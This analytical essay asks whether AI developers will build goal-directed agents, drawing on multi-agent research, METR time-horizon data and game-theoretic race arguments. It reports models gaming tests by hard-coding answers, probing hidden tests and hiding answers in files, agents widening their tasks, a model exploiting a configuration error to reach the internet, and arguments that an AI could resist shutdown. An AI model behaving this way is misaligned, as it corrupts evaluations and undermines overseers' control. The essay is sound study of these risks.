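Developers have compared single agents with teams, though mostly on their own products. In 2025 Anthropic tested a team of agents on research questions. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided each question among subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, and then combined their findings. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on this internal test.

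One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed.

A single agent is limited partly by its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. Suppose there are 70 companies, and the search for each brings in 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A single agent would have to handle 350,000 tokens, which would overflow a window of 200,000. Five subagents with 14 companies each would need only 70,000 tokens apiece, and they could pass on the names and leave out the rest of the web pages, which nobody needs.

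The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic found that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. According to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, token use alone explains 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

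The 90.2% figure therefore combines the benefit of dividing the work with the benefit of doing more of it. A stricter test would give the single agent the same budget, perhaps as several attempts or as a longer search with notes. The team might still win, because separate context windows are a practical way to use a large budget, but its lead would probably be smaller.

A customer may still be willing to pay for the improvement. Suppose a single agent answers 100 questions at $1 each and gets 40 right. A team that did 90% better would get 76 right, and at 3.75 times the price it would cost $375 instead of $100. The 36 extra correct answers would cost about $7.60 each, which a bank checking a merger would readily pay but most people with a casual question would not.

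According to the same summary, the team cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, with three to five subagents working at once. Five subagents, each as fast as the single agent, could cut the time by at most 80%, so some of the saving presumably came from elsewhere, perhaps from each agent running several searches at once.

This is good evidence for using many agents on work that divides easily, but much weaker evidence for Drexler's specialists. Opus and Sonnet are both general-purpose models, and the subagents differed mainly in what the lead agent asked them to find. The team was also centralised, with the lead agent planning the work and writing the answer.

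### Building something together

Coding is less suited to teams of agents, because each part of a program has to fit the others. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says that Anthropic's design is less effective for tasks whose parts are this closely connected. In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, went further and argued against using teams for this kind of work.

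*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with the company's co-founder Walden Yan, compares a team of agents to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. It gives the example of building a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. If one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, each has to guess the other's style, scale and speed, so the pieces may not fit together even if each is fine on its own.

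A small calculation shows how quickly such guesses cause trouble. Suppose two agents between them make 20 choices that nobody wrote down, and each choice has a 5% chance of clashing with the other agent's work. The chance of at least one clash is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Building a program involves hundreds of choices of this kind, whereas looking up the boards of two companies involves almost none. A single agent building a program can remember the choices it has already made.

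*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) also describes an earlier design for editing code, in which a large model wrote instructions and a small model carried them out. The small model often made the wrong edit because it misread slight ambiguities in the instructions. By 2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the edit and make it in one step. This is a clear case of integration beating a division of labour. It also fits Ngo's argument about interfaces well, because the two models communicated in human-readable language that wasn't precise enough.

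Yan bases his argument on the experience of his company, Cognition, which was selling a single agent. He doesn't compare the two designs on the same tasks with the same number of tokens. He also suggests that better models might solve the problem. He says people communicate their most important knowledge efficiently, but that this takes real intelligence, and that the agents of 2025 couldn't do it reliably enough to make a team of them worthwhile.

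Ten months later, Cognition was building systems with several agents. Yan's *Multi-Agents* describes what the company had learned from them. gu-log's *context-engineering*, a collection of articles on a software blog, summarises three designs that worked. In the first, a reviewing agent starts with a clean context and finds about two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. In the second, the working agent asks models from other leading developers for advice. In the third, a managing agent divides a large job into pieces, hands them out and combines the results. In all three, all changes come from a single line of work, and the other agents contribute ideas.

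The reviewer is the most interesting of these because it benefits from the separation that Yan warned about. An agent that has spent an hour on a program may read its own code as it meant to write it, while a reviewer that hasn't seen that hour has to read what is there. In the formula for shared mistakes, a fresh context lowers ρ, and advice from another developer's model probably lowers it further. The size of the benefit is unclear because the number of bugs doesn't show how many the first agent would have found by rereading its own work.

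Anthropic and Cognition disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they were looking at different kinds of work. The drug project contains both. Testing 200 candidate molecules is like looking up 70 boards, since the result for one molecule hardly affects how to test the next. Deciding whether to give up on a protein is more like writing a program, because it depends on the results so far and the reasons for earlier choices. A company with both kinds of work would probably want many agents to run the tests and a single agent or person to follow the whole project and make the decisions.

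That arrangement is less modular than Drexler's. The lead agent has a broader view than any of Drexler's services would need, and it does the job Ngo gave to the overseer. But neither company's results show that this agent has to do the other work itself or keep running after the project ends.

### When many agents are one system

If every agent in the project runs on the same weights, the company could be said to have one system or many, depending on what else the agents share.

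| Arrangement | Same weights? | Shared information? | Common goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negotiating copies of a buyer and a seller | Yes | Only what they tell each other | No |
| Anthropic's research team | No, it uses two models | Partly, through the lead agent | Yes, one question to answer |
| 1,000 copies with access to all of the drug company's files | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the regulator approves the tablet |
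| Specialised services from ten developers | No | Only what each service receives | Only if the client's instructions give them one |

For this question, a group of agents is one system to the extent that its members share information and act on a common plan. Identical weights aren't enough to make agents one system, as the negotiating copies show. If they were, two customers suing each other would be using the same agent whenever they used the same model. Identical weights aren't necessary either, since two different models worked on one plan in Anthropic's team.

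Ngo takes a similar view in *AGIs as collectives*, suggesting that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating AIs as a single AGI. He compares such a group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. It took millions of people learning from one another to take over the world, since no individual was clever enough to do it alone. He expects strong incentives to make many copies of any capable AI, so that they can do more work, and to put the copies in contact, so that they can share what they discover.

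There is a clear incentive to copy an agent, because another copy needs only the computing power to run it. How much agents gain from communicating depends on the task. Agents looking up company boards gain almost nothing from it, while agents searching for a new drug could save months by learning about each other's failures.

The drug company's copies can start sharing files and a plan without any new training. The company may therefore gradually end up with a unitary system without setting out to build one, as employees give the copies access to more files to save time.

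## Do long tasks require a system with long-term goals?

Even if the drug company's copies end up working as one system, their job ends when the regulator approves the tablet. But a company might get an agent with an open-ended goal without asking for one. It has good reason to buy AI that can handle longer and longer tasks, and some researchers think only a system that wants something can finish a long task.

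### Five reasons to expect goals

In 2019, Shah examined five reasons to think people would build goal-directed AI. He had already argued that superintelligence doesn't have to be goal-directed, so he asked whether people would build it that way anyway.

The simplest reason to build goal-directed AI is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replies that this only requires the person and the AI, as a combined system, to pursue the goal. A driver can use a route planner to get home even though the planner itself doesn't have that goal. Shah concedes that this reply gets weaker as AI improves. If an AI is far more intelligent than its user, the user does best to delegate nearly every decision to it, and the AI then does most of the work toward the goal.

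Goal-directed systems can also find methods that people miss, as AlphaGo did when it played a move against Lee Sedol that no expert had expected. Shah considers this a good argument for building them, because searching for whatever achieves a goal is one of the few known ways to exceed human performance. He recommends looking for other ways to get the same benefit, such as learning how people reason and then running that reasoning for longer than a person could.

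The third reason is that RL seems to aim at goal-directedness directly. An RL system should maximise its total future reward,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In the purest version, T is infinite and the system should care about reward for the rest of time. Shah replies that the RL systems of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked in training and coped badly with anything new, which is not how a system searching for the best action would behave. They also trained in episodes, such as a single game, so T was small. The choice of γ matters too. If it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%. Developers therefore decide how far ahead RL rewards a system for looking, although the goal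 it learns may not stop exactly where the rewards do.

Another argument is that the only generally intelligent beings we know of have goals. This is Ngo's starting point in *Comments on CAIS* for expecting open-ended agents. Shah thinks one species is very little evidence, even if octopuses and other clever animals enlarge the sample slightly. All of these species evolved, and developers could use a different method. Ngo thinks AI progress may resemble evolution more than careful design, because it depends on a partly random search with a lot of computing power. Today's language models partly fit both descriptions, since their training is a huge search but mostly rewards them for predicting text rather than for staying alive.

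The last reason to build goal-directed AI is predictability. A spectator can't predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but can predict that he will beat an amateur. Shah finds this a strange argument, because if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, we could predict only the catastrophe. He also expects developers to know much more about a real system than its goal. His reply doesn't fully answer the argument, since a delivery robot's customer may well care that it reaches the right door and not how it gets there, though that customer wants a predictable result from only one delivery.

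Shah concluded that people would probably develop goal-directed AI by default. The arguments from usefulness, new methods and predictability are about incentives, while those from RL and human intelligence are about what developers may get whether or not they want it.

### New instructions every morning

Shah's counterexample is an AI that receives a new instruction each morning and plans brilliantly for the rest of that day. The person who writes the instructions supplies the long-term direction. The drug company could run its whole project this way, and the only human time required would be a short meeting each day.

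The length of the plan matters because many instrumental subgoals are investments. Suppose the AI could spend k hours acquiring computing power that would then speed up the rest of its work by a fraction g. If its goal ends after T hours, the investment pays off only when

$$T > k\left(1+\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

If acquiring the computing power takes an hour and makes the work 10% faster, it is worthwhile only if the AI's goal lasts more than 11 hours. An AI with an eight-hour day would have no reason to acquire it, but one with a ten-year goal would. If acquiring it takes only five minutes, the threshold falls to 55 minutes. More capable AI would presumably acquire things faster, so a one-day limit offers less protection as ability grows. Shah thought that even his one-day planner would probably be unsafe if its planning were very powerful.

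He also distinguishes having a goal from adopting whatever goal the user has. If his assistant pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he switches, it was never really directed at X. Unlike a system with X as its own goal, it has no reason to stop him from changing his mind.

A commenter asked what would make the assistant switch from X to Y, since a system whose training ended while Shah was pursuing X would probably keep pursuing X. Shah agreed, but said he was imagining a system that keeps learning from its user. Language models have since made switching simpler. They are trained to follow instructions in general, so even after they stop learning, they will usually drop X when the user types Y.

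This makes a model's goals easy to replace, but it doesn't make them short-term. If a user types "keep raising the company's profits", a loyal assistant will adopt that open-ended goal, as the plan maker and executor did when a script kept calling them. The user can still replace the goal later, unless something in the assistant's plan prevents it.

### Wanting as the ability to overcome obstacles

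Nate Soares doubts that the ability to complete long tasks can be separated from goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023), he argued that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires were "more-or-less the same fact". By "wanting", he means only behaviour that brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

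He connects this to long tasks because they involve surprises. No plan for a ten-year project survives unchanged, so whoever carries it out has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. For example, if each step of a 50-step task has a 5% chance of going wrong, a system that can't recover finishes the task only about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). A system that can recover from nine out of ten problems finishes it about 78% of the time.

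Soares makes two further claims with less argument. One is that the outcome an AI steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its user requested. The other is that an AI that is generally good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

A later review on the same page as Soares's essay adds a point about incentives. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't seem to try hard to achieve distant goals on their own, but investors who want an AI that can found and run a company treat this as a fault to fix. If Soares is right, fixing it would create the kind of AI that the worried people fear.

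### Persistence that ends with the task

Critics of the essay replied that being good at reaching an outcome is different from preferring it. A system that can work out which actions would produce the most X may do equally well when asked about Y, so its skill at overcoming obstacles would serve whichever outcome the user names. Some of Soares's defenders accept that such a system would be much safer, but say that it still wants things in his sense while it works, and that whether people can control those wants is a separate issue. This defense preserves his claim in a weaker form. Companies would have an incentive to build systems that want what their instructions specify, but not necessarily systems with goals of their own.

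Some long tasks also contain few surprises. Soares mentions writing a long series of books with heavy foreshadowing, but an author can decide on the ending, write it down, and consult the note while drafting each chapter. A commenter similarly doubted that designing something requires the persistence needed to carry out a plan. In these cases, a document can keep the work on course largely without a lasting desire to reach the goal.

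The strongest reply is that a system can confine its persistence to an assigned task. Chess is one of Soares's own examples, and a chess program wants to win in his sense because it steers stubbornly towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But it stops when the game ends. Similarly, a coding agent may try 40 ways to fix a bug and then do nothing until its next job. Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect AI that handles longer tasks to be more stubborn, but how stubborn a system is doesn't determine which goals it pursues or when it stops.

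However, the reply is weaker for very long assignments. A drug project with a ten-year deadline has an end, but it is about 87,600 hours away. By the investment formula, it would be worth spending up to 11 months acquiring something that made the rest of the work 10% faster. An AI given the whole project as one goal would therefore have most of the instrumental subgoals of an AI with an open-ended goal, at least until the last few months. The company can avoid this by giving the AI a series of short goals, as Shah suggests. The dispute is then largely about how much performance the company would lose by doing so.

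The reviewer also suggests that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity. An employee, for example, can be determined to meet a deadline and still refuse to forge a signature. Developers could then give an AI long-term goals, provided that its desire to act with integrity reliably outweighed its desire to finish the project. They would need a way to check that it did.

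### How long are the tasks that AI can complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known attempt to measure the length of tasks that AI can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

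When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to the figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. For o3, an OpenAI model released earlier that year, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a curve of the kind METR uses has the form

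$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which gives these approximate predictions.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

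A company that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time therefore has to give it jobs much shorter than the 50% horizon. The two horizons are also less independent than they look. METR (2026) explains that its method is limited because the curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes at 50% success.

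In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR presumably had too few longer tasks to find where the best models start to fail.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and less precise than the earlier ones, but they suggest that horizons have grown well past 16 hours.

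A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, so none of these figures describes how long an AI has a goal. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could hand each problem to a different worker. An agent with a one-week horizon may finish its task in a day and have no goal afterwards. A thermostat may keep the same target temperature for 20 years, although everything it does is trivial.

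The figures still support part of Soares's argument. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string the steps together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which is close to what Soares means by getting around obstacles. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested adaptability more directly, and found that scores on a simple test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. However, models that are better in general tend to do better on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability itself improves SWE-bench scores.

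### Could reinforcement learning train a chief executive?

In 2019, Shah doubted that ordinary RL could train AI for very long tasks. To learn to be a chief executive, for example, a system would have to run a company many times from start to finish and learn from each outcome. If each attempt took five years and training needed 10,000 attempts, the developer would need thousands of companies or thousands of years. Shah accepted that a system might learn from parts of attempts and generalise to whole ones, but he didn't expect this to work. He thought developers would need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

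RL has gone further than this suggests, partly because tasks that take people a long time don't have to take AI a long time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a 40-hour programming task in eight hours. A thousand copies working in parallel could make 3,000 attempts a day. Working faster doesn't help a chief executive, who has to wait for customers to buy things and employees to learn their jobs, or a drug company whose patients have to take a tablet for a year before anyone knows if it works.

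The effect of RL has also been steadier than some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought greatly scaling up RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. He estimated that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If Faisal's figure of a doubling every 3.6 months is right, growth was still about tenfold a year, and the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

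Shah's doubt holds up better for work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that RL has improved coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is an example. METR's November tests included such tasks. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

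Real work also seems harder than the tests. In its second report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents at OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, still failed more than half the tasks in both groups, although METR's tests suggested a horizon of about a week. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

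In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the present gap, because tests that can be scored automatically leave out much of the messiness of real work. But OpenAI's figures hardly show slow progress on real work, since success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

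The overseer that Ngo describes, which would allocate work to all the other services, combines these difficulties. In *Comments on CAIS*, he accepts that developers could train many services to pursue only their current job, but he finds this much less clear for an overseer because it would need very long practice runs.

Suppose the drug company's overseer can spend $1 million this month on better toxicity data, which will save $10 million two years from now. If the company rewards the overseer for each month's results, it will learn not to spend the money. The company could instead reward it for the results of the whole project, and it would then learn to make such investments. But it would also learn to care about ten years of consequences, which is the situation Ngo fears. The company therefore has an incentive to give an AI longer-term goals, even if it never wanted an AI with goals of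 its own.

Alternatively, the company could keep the episodes short and have experts judge each month's decisions by their likely long-term value. The overseer would get credit for buying the data now, without waiting for the savings. This is roughly how a board assesses a manager who may leave before a project finishes. The method is only as good as the experts' judgement, and an overseer with much better judgement than theirs would sometimes lose reward for correct decisions. The overseer might also learn to make decisions that merely look good to the experts. A company that found the experts' judgement too expensive or too poor would be tempted to reward results instead, and to wait longer for them.

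### Do agents keep to their assignments?

Soares's claim that an AI may steer towards something other than its assigned goal is easier to test than his claim about wanting. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that capable agents often stick to a task but depart from what people meant by it.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it released in 2025, sometimes made programs pass their tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of solving the general problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that training rewards whatever cheating it fails to catch, and that longer tasks will require AI to take more initiative. Claude's cheating supports the first claim, but it is weaker evidence about long-term goals, because faking a test result helps the model only on that test.

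Similar behaviour made one model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

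This is the persistence Soares describes, aimed at a high score when the developers wanted a solution. METR believes prompts and surrounding software can affect the rate of cheating, so the rate doesn't measure a fixed trait of the model. The cheating was also confined to the tasks. To test Shah's distinction more directly, researchers could give an agent a new assignment halfway through an old one and check whether it gave up the resources it had gathered for the old assignment or quietly kept working on it.

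Agents can also extend a task beyond what the user asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews new AI models, reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" is common in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. His review collects impressions and isn't a controlled experiment, but it is useful evidence about demand because most of the feedback he found was negative. Customers who pay for a persistent agent apparently don't want it to decide how far the job extends.

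Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to circumvent boundaries about 85% less often than past models. Anthropic measured this itself, and a large reduction can still leave many attempts when millions of people use a model. But the company evidently expects customers to value an agent that works hard and stays within its limits. This is evidence of demand for agents that persist at a task without having open-ended goals.

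That demand works best against behaviour customers can see. Some users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that when they objected to its prepared answers, it began hiding them in other files.

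## Would an agent give its builder a strategic advantage?

Customers pay for an agent or a service, whichever does the job better. But an agent that did nothing extra for them could still be worth building if it let its owner capture a market, win a war or take control before anyone else could respond. A government or company that fears its rivals therefore also has to consider what happens if one of them acts first.

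Drexler claimed that agents offer no compelling value for military competition or for profit. He expected services to provide the same power earlier.

### Time to prepare defences

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people could use superintelligent services to protect the world before any superintelligent agent arrived. Some services would design attacks and others would design defences, in simulations set up to favour the attackers. People would then deploy the best defences, with far more resources than an attacker could gather, and monitor anyone who might be building up dangerous physical capabilities.

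An agent that appeared later would face opponents with equally intelligent help. Bostrom describes "superpowers", such as hacking or strategic planning, that would let a superintelligence dominate the world, but by his definition only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. The ability to break into any ordinary computer would be of little use if services had already replaced its software with versions they had proved secure.

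Dai asked where this period of "unopposed preparation" would come from. If people could assemble an agent from services, as he had argued, it would arrive at almost the same time as the services. He also thought Drexler had missed a motive. Many people would have a compelling reason to build an agent quickly if it could take over the world before the defences were ready.

Shah suspected that Drexler would deny that such an agent could take over, because it would not be much more capable than everyone else's services. Dai replied that Drexler would then need no special plan to defend against agents, since ordinary policing and military defence would be enough. Shah answered that Drexler wrote some of the later chapters for critics, including Shah himself, who thought agents would be more capable. On this reading, the plan is a fallback in case Drexler is wrong about how much value agents add.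 But the delay would matter much only if agents add a lot, which is also when people have the strongest reason not to wait.

The delay is also less likely to hold if more groups are able to break it. Suppose the defences take three years to build, and each group with access to the services independently has a 10% chance per year of assembling an agent. With one such group, there is a 73% chance that nobody assembles an agent before the defences are finished. With ten groups, the chance is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The plan would then face opposition from an early agent, though that agent would not necessarily defeat the half-built defences.

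One reason to expect some delay, according to Shah, is that long-term strategic planning may be among the last services to arrive. Dai found this plausible but didn't think Drexler had argued for it. A late arrival would help less than it seems to, because the people designing the defences would want the same planning service. Shah eventually agreed that the delay was an important point and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

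Reliably limiting what a rival state could do would also be politically difficult, because inspectors would need to know what was in its factories and data centres, and the state might well regard inspection as an attack. Drexler acknowledges that the transition depends on whether powerful actors see their interests as compatible, and he describes his account as a sketch. He also points out that an attempt to take control of the world would be hard to make without provoking pre-emptive opposition. This is a drawback of the strategy Dai feared, but only if others notice the attempt in time.

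### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how rivalry can create an incentive to build agents even when agents are worse for everyone. Two developers each choose between building services and building an agent. The table gives one developer's payoffs in made-up units.

| This developer's choice | The other builds services | The other builds an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 3 | 1 |
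| An agent | 4 | 2 |
| An agent, after subtracting 1.5 for accidents and liability | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, a developer gains 1 by building an agent, whatever the other developer does. So both build agents and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had built services. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff of 4 comes from being ahead of the other developer, and it disappears once both have agents.

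If a penalty takes 1.5 from the payoff of any developer that builds an agent, services become the better choice by 0.5 whatever the other developer does. Both developers then choose services and get 3, which is more than they got without the penalty, and neither incurs it. A developer can therefore sensibly ask for a law that would punish it for building an agent, as long as the law also applies to its rival.

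Suppose Drexler's defences cut the payoff for being the only developer with an agent from 4 to 2.5, and raised the other developer's payoff from 1 to 2.5. Services would then be the better choice whatever the other developer did, even without a penalty.

The developers might also cooperate if they played many rounds and could see each other's choices. The first to build an agent would gain 1 in that round, but if the other responded by building its own, both would get 2 instead of 3 in every later round. However, if the first agent lets its developer take over, the other developer never gets to respond, so the threat of retaliation does least to deter the most dangerous kind of advantage.

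### Who pays for the harm?

The 1.5 in the table is only the harm that falls on the builder. If H is the total expected harm from building an agent and b is the share of it that the builder bears, the agent is still the better choice when

$$b \cdot H < 1$$

If the total expected harm is 1.5, the builder chooses services only if it bears more than two-thirds of that harm. If the total is 30 and the builder bears 2%, its share is 0.6. That is less than its gain of 1, so it builds the agent even though the total expected harm is 30 times its gain.

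A builder could realistically pay for as little as 2% of the damage from a catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of damage, it couldn't pay for more than that, whatever a court decided. A government may not have to answer to a court at all. Liability therefore works better against moderate accidents than against the catastrophes people worry about most.

Shah argued that a risk of catastrophe lowers an agent's economic value, but this reduces the incentive to build one only if builders recognise the risk. He hoped it would be possible to convince all the relevant actors that goal-directed agents carry this risk.

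A condition that every developer must hold back is hard to meet. Suppose five developers could build an agent, and each has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, even though a typical developer judges the risk correctly.

Rivalry can turn the risk of an accident into a reason to build an agent. Suppose a developer thinks its own agent would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its rival's would have a 30% chance. It also expects the rival to build one unless someone else does so first. It would then conclude that building its own agent lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. In the first section's inequality, this makes p, the added probability of an accident, negative. Both developers can reason this way, but at least one of them must be wrong about having the safer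 agent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects this as a description of his company's strategy. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company aims for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy each other's safety practices because these attract staff and customers. But he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and that pausing development would be infeasible and undesirable. He concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach therefore leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

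### Military demand for fast decisions

Armed forces have a reason to want systems that act by themselves. A defensive missile may have to launch before a person could decide, and Drexler says military planners foresee growing pressure to let AI direct fast exchanges of fire. Waiting for a human check is much riskier in combat than in code review, because the side that waits may lose the battle.

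However, Drexler distinguishes tactics, where speed is often critical, from strategy, where he thinks the quality of the decision matters more. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for a very fast response. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also offer commanders excellent options. A commander could quickly choose one by instinct in an emergency, or approve a plan in advance that allowed for flexible responses. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because ceding increasingly important decisions would bring rising risks and shrinking benefits.

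This is persuasive about peacetime planning, but less so about a war between two sides that both have superintelligent advice. Drexler thinks surprises requiring a superhumanly fast change of strategy would be rare, especially for well-advised leaders. But an enemy with equally good advice would look for exactly those surprises. A gut choice from a list nobody has had time to read is also a weak check, and a plan approved in advance with "great flexibility" could leave most of the important decisions to the AI.

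Even so, the military demand that Drexler describes is mainly for systems that act. A missile interceptor's goal ends within minutes. A system that guards a border for 20 years never finishes its task, but it could do most of its work by responding to each intrusion, without planning years ahead. The case for an agent with its own long-term plan is strongest for directing a whole war, where commanders have the most to lose by giving up control.

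### What AI companies did in 2026

Employees of the companies building the most advanced AI have described their situation in much the same terms as the two-developer game. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

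*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a slowdown. It notes that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals depended on the companies acting together.

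Some developers slowed down anyway. OpenAI interrupted its reinforcement learning during the summer, then stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

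Anthropic gave up some of its lead too. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei believes probably used up much of a lead of several months. In November, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead.

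Anthropic also chose this delay without requiring its rivals to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that also recounts the Mythos delay, says that the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. But the post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

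These delays are evidence that competition doesn't force companies to move as fast as they can. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up a decisive advantage, because they lasted only weeks or months and the companies could expect to stay near the front. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident that could have become expensive for the company, so it fits the third row of the table better than it fits pure self-restraint.

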